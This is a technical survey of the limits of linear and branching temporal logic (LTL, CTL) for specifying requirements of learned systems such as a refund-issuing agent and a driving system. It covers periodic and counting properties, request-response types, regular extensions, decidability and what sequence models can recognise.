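# Requirements for Learned Systems beyond Propositional Temporal Logic

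## Traces, propositions and what LTL and CTL say

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, such as that an event never happens, that one event always follows another, or that a condition lasts until something ends it. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for computer programs in 1977, and E. Allen Emerson and Edmund Clarke introduced computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981. Engineers have since used both to check hardware and software. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) describes LTL as the main basic logic for specifications.

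Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code, also need requirements of this kind. For example, a company may want its customer-service agent never to pay a refund before looking up the customer. Many such requirements are easy to express in LTL, but others are not, partly because LTL and CTL build every formula from a fixed, finite list of yes-or-no statements, and partly because their operators can track only a limited amount of what has already happened.

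### Traces, atomic propositions and labels

A trace is the recorded sequence of events or states in one run of a system. One example of such a system is a customer-service agent, a language model that talks to customers and can call four tools. The tool `lookup` fetches a customer's record. `approve(order, amount)` records permission to refund that amount on that order, and `refund(order, amount)` pays it. `spawn(subagent)` starts a second model and hands it part of the job. A short run might produce the trace `lookup`, `approve(17, 40)`, `refund(17, 40)`.

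The other running example is a driving system. A camera delivers frames, a neural network lists the objects it detects in each frame, and a controller steers and brakes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a notation that gives each detected object an index number, a class such as "car", a probability such as 0.9, and a bounding box (the rectangle around the object in the image). Here the trace is the sequence of frames with their detections, together with what the car did.

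Neither logic works on these records directly. An atomic proposition is a statement that is simply true or false at each point of a trace, such as "the agent issues a refund" or "there is a pedestrian ahead". The labelling function is the rule that fixes which atomic propositions hold in a given state or observation. In the definition that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems*, uses, there is a finite set A of atomic propositions, and the labelling function maps every state to a subset of A. The agent's log above becomes

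{lookup}, {approve}, {refund}

and the order number and the amount are gone. With three propositions there are eight possible labels, however long the run and however detailed the log. If two events get the same label, no formula can treat them differently.

Propositions can also be finer, such as "refund above 100 euros". Bensalem and colleagues mention a specification for an unmanned aircraft that uses "horizontal intruder distance > 250". A proposition can include a numerical threshold as long as somebody fixes the threshold in advance and the system can tell whether the proposition is true. The aircraft specification assumes the second condition.

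### LTL

LTL formulas describe a single trace. Write σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … for the labels at successive positions. The formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with "not", "and", "or", "implies" (→) and the temporal operators. In the semantics that Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2021), in *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL*, set out, the cases that matter here are these:

- p holds at position i when p belongs to σᵢ;
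- X φ ("next") holds at i when φ holds at i + 1;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i when ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j;
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i when φ holds at some j ≥ i;
- G φ ("always") holds at i when φ holds at every j ≥ i;
- O φ ("once") holds at i when φ holds at some j ≤ i.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. The definitions assume that traces never end. If a log ends, one can add infinitely many empty labels after the last event.

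LTL expresses the following three requirements well. The agent must look up the customer before it pays anything (`G(refund → O lookup)`). Every complaint must eventually reach a human employee (`G(complaint → F handover)`). The car must brake in the step after it detects a pedestrian ahead (`G(pedestrian → X brake)`). The first formula holds on the three-event log above because the only refund is at position 2 and a lookup is at position 0.

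One bit of memory is enough to track each of the three. The bit records whether a lookup has occurred yet for the first, whether a complaint is still open for the second, and whether the previous frame contained a pedestrian for the third.

The operator O looks backwards, and the original LTL had only forward-looking operators. Cimatti and colleagues recall that past operators add no expressive power, though they can make formulas shorter. For instance, the first requirement has a purely forward-looking equivalent, though most people would rather read the version with O. The equivalent is `¬(¬lookup U (refund ∧ ¬lookup))`, which means that no refund occurs without a lookup at the same step or earlier.

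### CTL, and where the two logics part

A system usually has many possible runs. The standard model for describing all of them is a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, transitions between states, and a labelling function. Every state has at least one outgoing transition, so every run can always continue. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) defines an LTL formula as holding of a Kripke structure when all infinite paths from the initial states satisfy it.

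CTL formulas describe the tree of possible futures from a state. Each temporal operator is paired with a path quantifier, either A ("on all continuations") or E ("on some continuation"). So `AG p` holds in a state when p is true at every state in its tree, and `EF p` holds when at least one continuation reaches a state where p is true.

Nesting these gives `AG EF p`, which means that from every state the system can reach, it can still reach a state where p holds. In Khalimov's example, p is "reset". For the customer-service agent, p might be "a human takes over the conversation". The formula then requires that a human always be able to take over, even if none ever does.

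No LTL formula is equivalent to `AG EF p`. An LTL property that holds in a system still holds after some of the system's runs are removed, but a requirement that something remain possible may not. *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) gives the proof for the simpler `EF p`, and it also works for `AG EF p`. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to `AG EF p`. Take a system with two states, s and t, where p is true only in t. From s the system can stay in s or move to t, and from t it can only stay in t. `AG EF p` holds in s, so φ must hold on every run from s. If we delete the transition from s to t, the system can only loop in s, and `AG EF p` becomes false there. But the deletion only removed runs, so φ still holds on every remaining run from s, which contradicts the equivalence.

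Conversely, LTL can express a property that CTL cannot. The formula `FG p` means that from some point on, p holds forever. If p is "no tool call", for example, the formula requires the agent to stop making tool calls at some point. The obvious CTL candidate, `AF AG p`, expresses a different property. Consider a system that starts in the first of three states. In the first state, p is true, and the system may stay there forever or move to the second. In the second, p is false, and the system must move to the third. In the third, p is true, and the system stays there. Every run satisfies `FG p`, but `AF AG p` fails because a run that stays in the first state can always still move to the second, so it never reaches a state from which p is guaranteed to hold forever. This example rules out only `AF AG p`. To rule out every CTL formula, Emerson and Halpern construct pairs of models that agree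 on all CTL formulas up to a given length but differ on the property.

So neither logic contains the other. Emerson and Halpern also defined a larger language, CTL*, that allows A or E in front of any LTL formula and therefore covers both. They thought LTL was generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the property of interest usually has to hold on all runs. They saw a need for branching time when a specification must guarantee that alternatives exist.

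### Monitoring, model checking and satisfiability

Three different questions can involve the same formula.

Monitoring checks whether one trace satisfies a formula, either during the run or afterwards. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) puts this in mathematical terms as the word problem, which is to decide whether a particular execution belongs to the set of valid ones. Model checking determines whether every possible run of a model of the system satisfies the formula. Satisfiability checking uses only the formula and determines whether some trace (for CTL, some Kripke structure) makes it true. Its main use is to catch contradictory requirements, such as the combination of "answer every complaint with a refund in the next step", "never pay refunds" and "expect at least one complaint".

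LTL and CTL also differ in computational complexity. Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Khalimov gives this as one reason Emerson and Clarke introduced CTL. Satisfiability for CTL is harder than CTL model checking, but it is decidable. Emerson and Halpern showed in an earlier paper that every satisfiable CTL formula has a small finite model, and gave an exponential-time decision procedure.

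When the system is a neural network, model checking is usually the task that has to be given up, and size is only part of the reason. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg notes that ordinary software often has more than 10^100 states, and that engineers build the large model from small ones that a person can check by hand. A network has no such parts; as Bensalem and colleagues point out, neurons do not have a clear meaning in the way that program variables do. Some methods prove properties of networks directly, but the bounded methods in the 2023 survey by Bensalem and colleagues reached only about 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in real use already had millions. These methods mostly prove that a small disturbance of one input leaves the output class unchanged, which is useful to know about a single moment but far from a guarantee about a whole conversation or drive.

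Monitoring requires only execution traces, not a model, which is why *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) recommends it for black-box cases such as autonomous systems. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about partially observable systems in *Runtime Verification*. One can also still check satisfiability, because it depends only on the formula, but for the same reason the result gives no information about what the network will do.

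A middle course is to model the ordinary program around the network, including its permission checks and tool interfaces, and let the model allow every output the network might produce. If an LTL formula holds in this model, it also holds in the real system, because every run of the real system is also a run of the model. If the formula fails in the model, the failure may or may not occur in practice, so monitoring has to check for it at run time. The guarantee does not extend to CTL formulas such as `AG EF p`, because the state with p may be reachable in the model only through an output that the real network never produces. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working group's report on runtime verification, describes this kind of combination, in which one can move between model checking and monitoring by choosing how coarse the abstraction is.

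A monitor, however, has only a finite piece of one run. This is enough to catch any violation of `G(refund → O lookup)`, because a single refund with no lookup so far violates it. Cimatti and colleagues call such requirements safety properties, meaning that every violation shows within a finite part of the trace. By contrast, no finite piece of an unfinished run can show whether `G(complaint → F handover)` holds, because the handover might still come, and a further complaint might still go unanswered. In practice one adds a deadline or waits for the conversation to close. `AG EF p` concerns runs that did not happen, so one trace cannot refute it. Branching requirements therefore mostly cannot be checked on a system that one can only observe, and linear ones matter more for such a system.

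### Six requirements that do not fit

Each of the following breaks a different assumption behind LTL.

1. *Every second step must be a checkpoint*, with the steps in between left free. This needs the parity of the position, and LTL expresses only the star-free properties, which rule out counting modulo a number. CTL does no better: *Extended Computation Tree Logic* (2010) lists "q holds at all even moments" among the properties that it cannot express.

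2. *Each request needs its own answer.* The formula `G(request → F answer)` accepts three requests followed by a single answer. To do better one must count the open requests, and their number has no upper limit, whereas a finite-state automaton can do the work of any LTL formula.

3. *A subagent's permission ends when its call returns.* If the subagent has spawned a subagent of its own, the next return in the log closes the inner call and not the outer one. LTL operators follow the order of the log and assume that this order is all the structure there is.

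4. *A refund needs an approval for that same order.* `G(refund → O approve)` accepts an approval for order 17 followed by a refund on order 52. With three orders one could write the formula three times, with separate propositions for each, but new order numbers keep coming and the list of propositions must be finite and fixed.

5. *A pedestrian must not vanish between frames.* When two people stand at the kerb and the detector loses one of them, the proposition "pedestrian" is still true. LTL assumes that a state is nothing more than a set of truth values, and this requirement is about individual objects that keep an identity and have a position.

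6. *No refund unless the customer consented.* Here the formula is no problem at all: `G(refund → O consented)` has the same shape as the lookup rule. It breaks the assumption that somebody has already supplied the labelling function. A customer writes "fine, if there's no other way", no tool call records consent, and a person or another model has to decide whether "consented" belongs in the label, and may get it wrong.

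## Periodic properties that need only finite memory

The first of the six requirements, a checkpoint at every second step, is the kind of case behind the slogan that LTL cannot count. Taken literally, the slogan is false. "The agent pays at most three refunds" is an ordinary LTL formula:

`¬F(refund ∧ XF(refund ∧ XF(refund ∧ XF refund)))`

Each `XF refund` moves to a strictly later refund, so the part after the negation describes a trace with at least four refunds. With a limit of 100, the formula mentions "refund" 101 times, and no equivalent formula avoids this kind of growth. The nesting depth of a formula is the largest number of temporal operators that sit inside one another. In *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022) prove that a formula of depth n has the same truth value on two traces that differ only in how many times in a row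 some block of events repeats, if both counts exceed n. A formula that accepts 100 refunds in a row and rejects 101 therefore needs a depth of at least 100.

LTL cannot count in a cycle. Let p stand for "this step is a checkpoint". The requirement that p holds at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on is known in the literature as even(p). One bit of memory is enough to check it, as for the lookup rule, but the lookup bit changes only once, whereas the parity bit changes at every step.

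### Why no formula works

The obvious formula, `p ∧ G(p → XXp)`, is stricter than the requirement that p hold at every even position. G also applies to the odd positions, so an optional checkpoint at position 1 makes checkpoints at 3, 5, 7 and so on mandatory. A trace with checkpoints only at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, … therefore meets the requirement but violates the formula. Writing the positions out, as in `p ∧ XX(p ∧ XX(p ∧ …))`, is clumsy but correct as long as runs have a fixed length limit. For an agent whose runs always stop after 50 steps, this takes 25 copies of p.

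In that case no formula succeeds, as Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved. Let tᵢ be the trace in which p holds for the first i positions, fails once, and then holds forever. Wolper's theorem states that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every tᵢ with i greater than n.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Throughout, |f|ᵢ denotes the truth value of f on tᵢ, and we assume i > n.

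- The proposition p is true on tᵢ, because i is at least 1.
- For "not" and "and", the claim follows at once from the claim for the parts.
- For `X f`, removing the first step of tᵢ leaves tᵢ₋₁, so |X f|ᵢ = |f|ᵢ₋₁. Since f has only n − 1 "next" operators and i − 1 > n − 1, the induction hypothesis applies to f.
- For `G f`, the value is |f|ᵢ ∧ |f|ᵢ₋₁ ∧ … ∧ |f|ₙ₊₁ ∧ |G f|ₙ. By the hypothesis every term except the last has the same value, so the whole reduces to |f|ₙ₊₁ ∧ |G f|ₙ, which does not depend on i.
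- For `f U g`, the same unrolling gives |g|ₙ₊₁ ∨ (|f|ₙ₊₁ ∧ |f U g|ₙ), which does not depend on i either.

Position i is the only position of tᵢ where p is false, so even(p) is true on tᵢ when i is odd and false when i is even. Its truth value therefore keeps switching as i grows, while a formula's truth value stops switching once i exceeds n. Hence no formula expresses even(p), and Wolper draws the same conclusion for every period of two or more.

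The version with repeated blocks also applies to cycles that count events instead of positions. Suppose each `toggle` event switches an agent's test mode on or off, and the log records the toggles but not the mode. The requirement "no real refund in test mode" then depends on whether the number of toggles so far is odd. Once i is large enough, any given LTL formula has the same truth value whether a refund follows i or i + 1 consecutive toggles, so LTL cannot express this requirement either.

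CTL's path quantifiers add no expressive power here. The trace tᵢ is also a Kripke structure, a chain of i + 2 states whose last state loops to itself. It has a single run, so A ("on all continuations") and E ("on some continuation") mean the same thing in every state, and erasing them from a CTL formula does not change its truth value. The result is an LTL formula with the same number of "next" operators, and Wolper's theorem applies to it. The same erasure works for CTL*.

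### Exactly what LTL can express

The boundary Wolper found has several independent descriptions. *Closing star-free closure* (Place and Zeitoun, 2023) lists them for finite traces as a single theorem. A set of finite traces has an LTL formula exactly when it has a formula of first-order logic over order, which quantifies over positions, compares them with "<", and states which propositions hold at them. Both are equivalent to having a star-free expression, a regular expression that uses union, concatenation and complement but no star (the "repeat any number of times" operator). Hans Kamp proved the link between temporal and first-order logic, and Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert proved the link between first-order logic and star-free expressions. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed that star-free expressions correspond to an algebraic condition, aperiodicity.

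Boker and colleagues call an automaton counter-free if any word that leads from a state back to itself when repeated n times also does so when read once. The natural automaton for even(p) has the states "checkpoint due" and "free step". Reading p twice from "checkpoint due" leads back there, but reading it once does not, so the automaton counts modulo two and is not counter-free. For finite traces, LTL can express a property exactly when the smallest automaton for that property is counter-free.

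A property written with a star can still be star-free, because some expressions with a star have equivalents without one. For example, (ab)*, in which a and b alternate, consists of the empty trace and all finite traces that start with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. But (aa)*, the traces made of an even number of a's, has no star-free equivalent.

The equivalences also hold for infinite traces, although proving this took several decades. Boker and colleagues credit the results on star-free expressions and first-order logic to Richard Ladner and Wolfgang Thomas, the algebraic result to Dominique Perrin, and the LTL result to Kamp together with Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi. Because of Kamp's result, people had called temporal logic "expressively complete". Wolper thought this was a poor label for computer science, since first-order logic itself cannot express even(p).

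Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* that the theorem yields an algorithm, so an engineer who has a finite automaton for a requirement can use a program to check whether an equivalent LTL formula exists. Even if one exists, it may be hard to read. The translation from counter-free automata to LTL by Boker and colleagues can produce formulas of triple-exponential length, and it was, to their knowledge, the first translation with any bound of this kind.

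### Logics that cover all regular properties

A finite automaton can check even(p), so the property is ω-regular. Several extensions of LTL express all ω-regular properties. The failed formula shows that these extensions need a way to mark the even positions that does not depend on where p holds.

Quantified LTL does this with an invisible clock. Wolper gives the formula:

`∃q (q ∧ G(q → X¬q) ∧ G(¬q → Xq) ∧ G(q → p))`

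The first three conjuncts force q to be true at the even positions and false at the odd ones, and the last requires p wherever q is true. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) defines `∃q ψ` to hold on a trace when changing only the truth values of q along the trace can make ψ true, so the trace does not have to record q.

Wolper preferred to add operators. His extended temporal logic (ETL) has one operator for every right-linear grammar, a set of rules that generates a word from left to right. The rules V₀ → a V₁ and V₁ → b V₀ generate only the infinite word ababab…. Assigning p to a and "true" to b gives the operator even(p). A later version, in *Reasoning about infinite computation paths*, has one operator for every finite automaton.

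Linear dynamic logic (LDL) writes the pattern into the formula as a regular expression:

`[(true; true)*] p`

The box means that p holds at every position reachable from the current one by a stretch of trace that matches the expression, and this expression matches every stretch of even length. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) has a similar "always" operator that takes an automaton as a parameter. With an automaton for words of even length, the operator expresses "every other position satisfies φ".

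The linear mu-calculus, which uses fixed points, has the shortest formula, `νZ.(p ∧ XXZ)`. It denotes the largest set Z of positions such that p holds at each position in Z and the position two steps later is also in Z. `G(p → XXp)` was meant to express this requirement. An extra checkpoint at position 1 doesn't affect whether the mu-calculus formula holds at position 0, because position 1 need not belong to Z.

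The Property Specification Language (PSL), which hardware designers use and which has been an IEEE standard since 2005, has the same ability. The PSL formula `{{true; true}[*]; true} |-> p` requires p to hold at the last position of every odd-length prefix, that is, at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on.

All five logics have the same expressive power on infinite traces. They differ in the cost of checking whether a formula is satisfiable:

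| Logic | What it adds to LTL | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantified LTL | quantifiers over propositions | nonelementary |
| ETL | an operator for each right-linear grammar | PSPACE-complete |
| LDL | regular expressions inside the operators | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear mu-calculus | least and greatest fixed points | PSPACE-complete |
| PSL (linear part) | regular expressions with intersection | EXPSPACE-complete |

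"Nonelementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time or memory needed. Simple formulas in quantified LTL need less than this figure suggests. *Behavioral QLTL* (2021) states that satisfiability is k-EXPSPACE-complete for formulas whose quantifiers switch k times between "there exists" and "for all", so each switch adds one exponential. The formula for even(p) has no switch, and since satisfiability already asks whether some trace exists, one can drop the leading `∃q` and test the rest as plain LTL. Switches appear when checking whether one quantified requirement implies another, because negating the second turns its "there exists" into "for all".

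For periodic requirements, LDL and the mu-calculus are no harder to reason about than LTL in the worst case, and PSL is harder only because its expressions allow intersection. However, Wolper notes that adding operators for context-free grammars, which can match nested brackets, would make satisfiability undecidable.

### Putting the clock into the trace

Engineers can stay with plain LTL by having the logging program add a proposition `even` to the label of every second event, starting with the first. The requirement then becomes `G(even → p)`. Wolper's argument no longer applies, because removing the first step of tᵢ now leaves a trace whose `even` labels are shifted by one position from those of tᵢ₋₁.

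The bit of memory is now in the logging program instead of the formula, so the formula is correct only if the program keeps the bit correctly. If the program restarts the clock after a crash, a monitor may from then on check for checkpoints at the wrong steps. Adding `even ∧ G(even → X¬even) ∧ G(¬even → X even)` catches this error whenever the restart breaks the alternation, and gives Wolper's quantified formula without its quantifier.

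It does not catch a lost event if the logger advances the clock only for events that it records, because the clock then alternates perfectly over an incomplete log. Quantified LTL would miss the event too, because it also counts positions in the log. The same problem arises when a new version of the logger writes retries as separate entries, so that what used to be step 4 is now step 5. The meaning of "every second step" depends on a decision about what counts as a step, and the formula with `even` makes that decision easy to overlook.

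A position clock also doesn't help express the test-mode rule, which depends on whether the number of toggles is even or odd. Place and Zeitoun list separate extensions of first-order logic for the two cases, one with predicates for a position modulo a number and one with predicates for the number of occurrences of a letter modulo a number. For the toggles, the useful extra proposition would be `test_mode` itself. More generally, finitely many extra propositions can encode a finite automaton's state, so adding propositions works for every ω-regular property.

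### Properties that memoryless strategies can satisfy

A large family of requirements, the ω-regular positional properties, needs no clock. Newman and Plummer (2026) proved in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* that LTL can express all of them, whether the labels are on edges or on states. The definition of positional uses a game on a labelled graph. The current state determines whether the system or its environment chooses the next edge, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace has the required property. A strategy is positional, or memoryless, if each move depends only on the current state. A property is positional if, in every such game, the system has a single positional strategy that wins from every state from which it can win.

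The idea of the proof, for labels on edges, explains why even(p) is excluded. Each finite beginning of a trace has a set of continuations that would satisfy the property. An earlier result shows that for a positional property these sets form a chain, in which one of any two contains the other, and for an ω-regular property there are finitely many of them. Repeating a block of events can then move through the chain in only one direction, so it must eventually stop moving and cannot cycle. (A second argument covers blocks inside a part of the trace that itself repeats forever.) The sets for even(p) do not form a chain. After an even number of steps p is due at once, and after an odd number it is due one step later, so neither set contains the other. A player who reaches the same state after three steps from one starting point and after four from another may therefore have to move differently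 in the two cases.

The converse of the theorem is false. The formula `Fp ∧ Fq` ("visit both p and q") is in LTL, but a player between the two places has to remember which one is already done. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to write the formulas. Newman and Plummer looked for a convenient language of positional properties closed under "and", "or" and "not", and found that under some further algebraic conditions such a language must exclude even "p holds infinitely often".

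The result gives some support to the claim that LTL is enough for any learned controller that picks its action from the current state alone. But it concerns games in which the system must win against every move of the environment, and many controllers instead learn to do well on average.

### What sequence models can recognise

The same boundary runs through the neural networks themselves. A state-space model is an alternative to the transformer that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers h as its memory. In Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, each layer updates the vector by the rule

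hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

where xₜ is the current input, the gate is a matrix and inc(xₜ) is a vector to add. In a diagonal model the gate may depend on the input, but it has non-negative entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a time-invariant model the gate can be any matrix, but it stays the same at every step.

With a fixed number of bits per value, diagonal models can recognise every property of finite traces that LTL can express, but they cannot recognise (aa)*. When the input repeats one symbol, each coordinate of the vector only rises or only falls, and since it has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. From then on the model's output is the same for even and odd lengths, much as a formula's truth value is on Wolper's traces. This depends on the gates being non-negative, because a gate of −1 would flip the sign of a coordinate at every step and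 so record the parity.

Time-invariant models can recognise (aa)*. Their gate can be a matrix that shifts a single 1 around a cycle of m places, which gives the position modulo m. Alsmann and colleagues show that these models recognise every property expressible in a weaker temporal logic with "previous step" and "at some earlier point", extended with tests of the position modulo a number. They conjecture that such models cannot handle "since", the backward-looking counterpart of "until". Models that mix both kinds of layer can handle both "since" and the modulo tests.

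Transformers without positional encodings (extra inputs that give each symbol's position) also stay within LTL in the idealised form that Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) study in *Unique Hard Attention*. With finite precision and attention only to earlier symbols, they match full LTL if each attention step selects a single position and takes the rightmost one in a tie. If they take the leftmost one instead, or use the soft attention of ordinary transformers, they match only the fragment whose sole temporal operator is "at some earlier point". *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes that this fragment cannot even express "the last symbol was a". Finite-precision positional encodings add predicates on positions, so they serve the same purpose as the clock proposition.

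Most of the positive results for state-space models show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The impossibility result for diagonal models holds for all weights, and therefore for any training method. All of these results concern whether a network could recognize a property and so serve as a monitor for it. They do not show whether an agent built on such a network will make its own checkpoints on time.

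If the number of bits of precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, diagonal state-space models can also compare how often different events have occurred so far. Alsmann and colleagues give the example of traces with some number of a's, followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. No finite automaton can recognise these traces, so none of the logics in the table can describe them.

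## Properties that need an unbounded count

The second of the six requirements was that each request gets its own answer, which `G(req → F resp)` does not guarantee. Whether one answer to several requests is acceptable depends on the application. A guest who waves at a waiter twice needs one visit, but a customer who puts two coins into a vending machine expects two items. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications*, sort such requirements into six types with three yes-or-no questions:

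1. May a new request arrive while another is pending?
2. If several requests are pending, does one answer settle them all?
3. May an answer come when nothing is pending?

| Type | Several pending? | One answer settles all? | Unrequested answers? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | calling a waiter |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | sending a message, possibly several times, until an acknowledgement arrives |
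| 3 | yes | no | yes | a message broker that must pass on every message at least once |
| 4 | yes | no | no | a vending machine |
| 5 | no | – | yes | a client with a numbered ticket at a reception desk |
| 6 | no | – | no | a light switch, with "on" as the request and "off" as the answer |

The same system can need different types depending on the point of view. The client at the reception desk holds one ticket at a time, which gives type 5, but the desk has many tickets open at once and must serve each of them, which gives type 3. For the customer-service agent, "every complaint reaches a human" is type 1 if one handover covers all of the customer's complaints so far, and type 3 if each complaint needs its own reply.

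LTL can express types 1, 2, 5 and 6. Type 5, for instance, becomes `G(req → X resp)` if we assume that every step is a request or an answer. Real logs contain other events, and a harmless `lookup` between request and answer would violate this formula. For such logs, Aiba and colleagues suggest `G(req → X(¬req U resp))`.

### Why types 3 and 4 are not regular

Type 3 requires that each request can have a later answer of its own. Aiba and colleagues prove that a finite trace meets this requirement exactly when every suffix (every final stretch of the trace) contains at least as many answers as requests. The requirement implies this condition because any suffix that contains a request also contains its later answer. For the converse, we read the trace from left to right, add each request to a list, and let each answer remove one request if the list is not empty. If a request is still on the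 list at the end, we look at the suffix that starts just after the list was last empty. Every answer in this suffix removed one of its requests, and some requests remain, so it contains more requests than answers.

Comparing the total numbers of requests and responses is not enough to check that every request is answered. The trace resp, resp, req has more responses than requests, but it ends with an unanswered request.

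Type 4 also forbids unrequested answers. It holds exactly when every prefix of the trace contains at least as many requests as answers and the whole trace contains equal numbers of each.

A pumping argument shows that no finite automaton can check either type. Suppose an automaton with n states could. It would have to accept n requests followed by n answers. While reading the n requests it passes through n + 1 states, counting the one it starts in, so it visits some state twice. The k requests between the two visits form a loop, and repeating the loop once does not affect the rest of the run. The automaton therefore also accepts n + k requests followed by n answers, although k requests have no answer.

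Adding regular expressions or fixed points to LTL, as LDL and the linear mu-calculus do, therefore doesn't help. A context-free grammar does, because its rules can pair up symbols. Aiba and colleagues give the rule

S → S req S resp | S resp | ε

for type 3, where ε is the empty trace, and removing the middle option gives type 4. They also write both types in a variant of CaRet, a temporal logic for matching calls with returns.

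### Counting LTL

Several logics add counts to LTL directly. In Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), *Counting LTL*, "until" and "eventually" can carry a condition on how often something happens along the way. Their example concerns two programs that share a resource which only one of them may use at a time:

`G(req₁ → F[#cs₂ ≤ 5] cs₁)`

For example, a property can require that whenever program 1 asks for the resource, it eventually gets it, and that program 2 uses the resource for at most five steps between the request and the grant. In general, a condition compares a positively weighted sum of counts to a constant.

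Counting LTL can express only what LTL can. Each use by program 2 lowers the remaining allowance from 5 to 4, then to 3, and so on, so a translation into LTL has to distinguish only finitely many cases. But counting LTL formulas can be shorter. To say that some stretch of the trace contains k a's and no b, an LTL formula needs a nesting depth of at least k − 1, whereas a counting LTL formula can include the number k directly. Satisfiability is harder, however: it is EXPSPACE-complete for counting LTL, compared with PSPACE-complete for LTL.

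Types 3 and 4 compare two counts that can both keep growing, so they need subtraction. Decker and Pirogov (2019), in *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic*, allow negative weights. If `end` marks the close of the log, one can then write type 4 as

`¬F[#resp − #req ≥ 1] true ∧ F[#resp − #req ≥ 0] end`

The first half forbids any prefix with more answers than requests, and the second requires that by the end the answers have caught up.

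Satisfiability is undecidable when formulas can subtract one count from another. Laroussinie and colleagues prove this for conditions that only compare the difference of two counts with a constant. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs whose only data are two non-negative integers that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts. A trace can list the program's steps, with one proposition for "counter C goes up", one for "C goes down" and one for "C is tested and equals zero". The value of C is the number of ups minus the number of downs. A formula can require that this difference never be negative and that it be 0 whenever the third proposition holds. Ordinary LTL can enforce the order of the instructions. The conjunction of these conditions with "the program eventually halts" is satisfiable exactly when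 the program halts.

### Frequencies, averages and domination

Requirements on learned systems are often about rates, such as meeting a deadline in at least 95% of cases. *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2012) relaxes "until" to express such requirements. The formula `φ U^c ψ` holds if ψ holds at some position n and φ holds at at least a fraction c of the n positions before it. So `ontime U^0.95 close` means at least 95% of the steps before the close of the session are on time.

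The position n need not be the first where ψ holds. If "handover" replaces "close" and a conversation can have several handovers, a bad start followed by a handover does not violate the formula as long as the share recovers before a later handover. A requirement about the first handover needs a different formula.

Frequency LTL can express properties that are not regular, and even some that no context-free grammar can describe. An example uses traces that consist of some a's, then some b's, then some c's, and then d forever. The formula `a U^1/3 G d` requires at least a third of the letters before the d's to be a's. Adding the same requirement for b and c forces the numbers of a's, b's and c's to be equal, since three shares of at least one third can only add up to one if each is exactly one third.

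Satisfiability for frequency LTL is undecidable, again because formulas can describe two-counter machines. *Erratum to “Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic”* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) corrects an error in the proof published in 2012 without changing the theorem. The 2012 paper also identifies a fragment with decidable satisfiability, in which no frequency operator may appear under a negation or on the left-hand side of another frequency operator. The fragment still contains the a, b, c example, so a logic can express non-regular properties and remain decidable.

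*The logic of temporal domination* (Studer, 2023) adds an operator that compares counts without an explicit number. `A ≪ B` holds if, for every number n, there is a later point by which B has held at least n more times than A. If neither A nor B dominates the other, Studer writes `A ~ B`, meaning that the two hold almost equally often. The formula `p ~ ¬p` requires the difference between the number of steps with p and the number without p to always stay within some fixed limit.

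This property is not regular either. Suppose an automaton with N states accepts exactly the infinite traces that have it. It must accept the trace in which N steps with p alternate with N steps without p forever. Each block with p contains a loop, and going round each loop once more gives another accepting run. The blocks with p are now longer than those without, so the surplus of p grows without limit. Studer's proof uses a formula that limits the surplus of p but not that of ¬p, and the loop argument covers that formula too.

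Studer's note leaves open whether satisfiability is decidable. There is some reason to hope it is, because the logic is closely related to automata that change their counters but never read them during a run. Acceptance depends only on whether each counter stays within bounds in the long run, so these automata cannot test for zero as a two-counter machine does. For the same reason, they cannot express "never more answers than requests", the rule a vending machine needs.

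Averaging LTL replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a value. For example, the long-run average of p is the share of steps at which p holds, taken over longer and longer prefixes. The property "the average of p is at least one half" is also not regular. The proof is the same as for `p ~ ¬p`, except that the repeated loops are those in the blocks without p, which brings the share below one half.

### Cheap to monitor, hard to reason about

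Monitoring these properties still takes little memory and computation. For type 4, the monitor keeps one integer, adds 1 for each request, subtracts 1 for each answer, and reports a violation if the integer falls below zero or is not zero at the end. After a million events, the integer needs at most about 20 bits. For type 3, the monitor leaves the integer at zero when an unrequested answer arrives, and it can give a verdict only when the log closes.

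Frequencies work the same way. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that subtracts a fixed amount at every step and adds a fixed amount at every step where φ holds. For `ontime U^0.95 close`, the net effect is to add 1 for each on-time step and subtract 19 for each late one. The share of on-time steps is at least 95% exactly when the total at the close is not negative.

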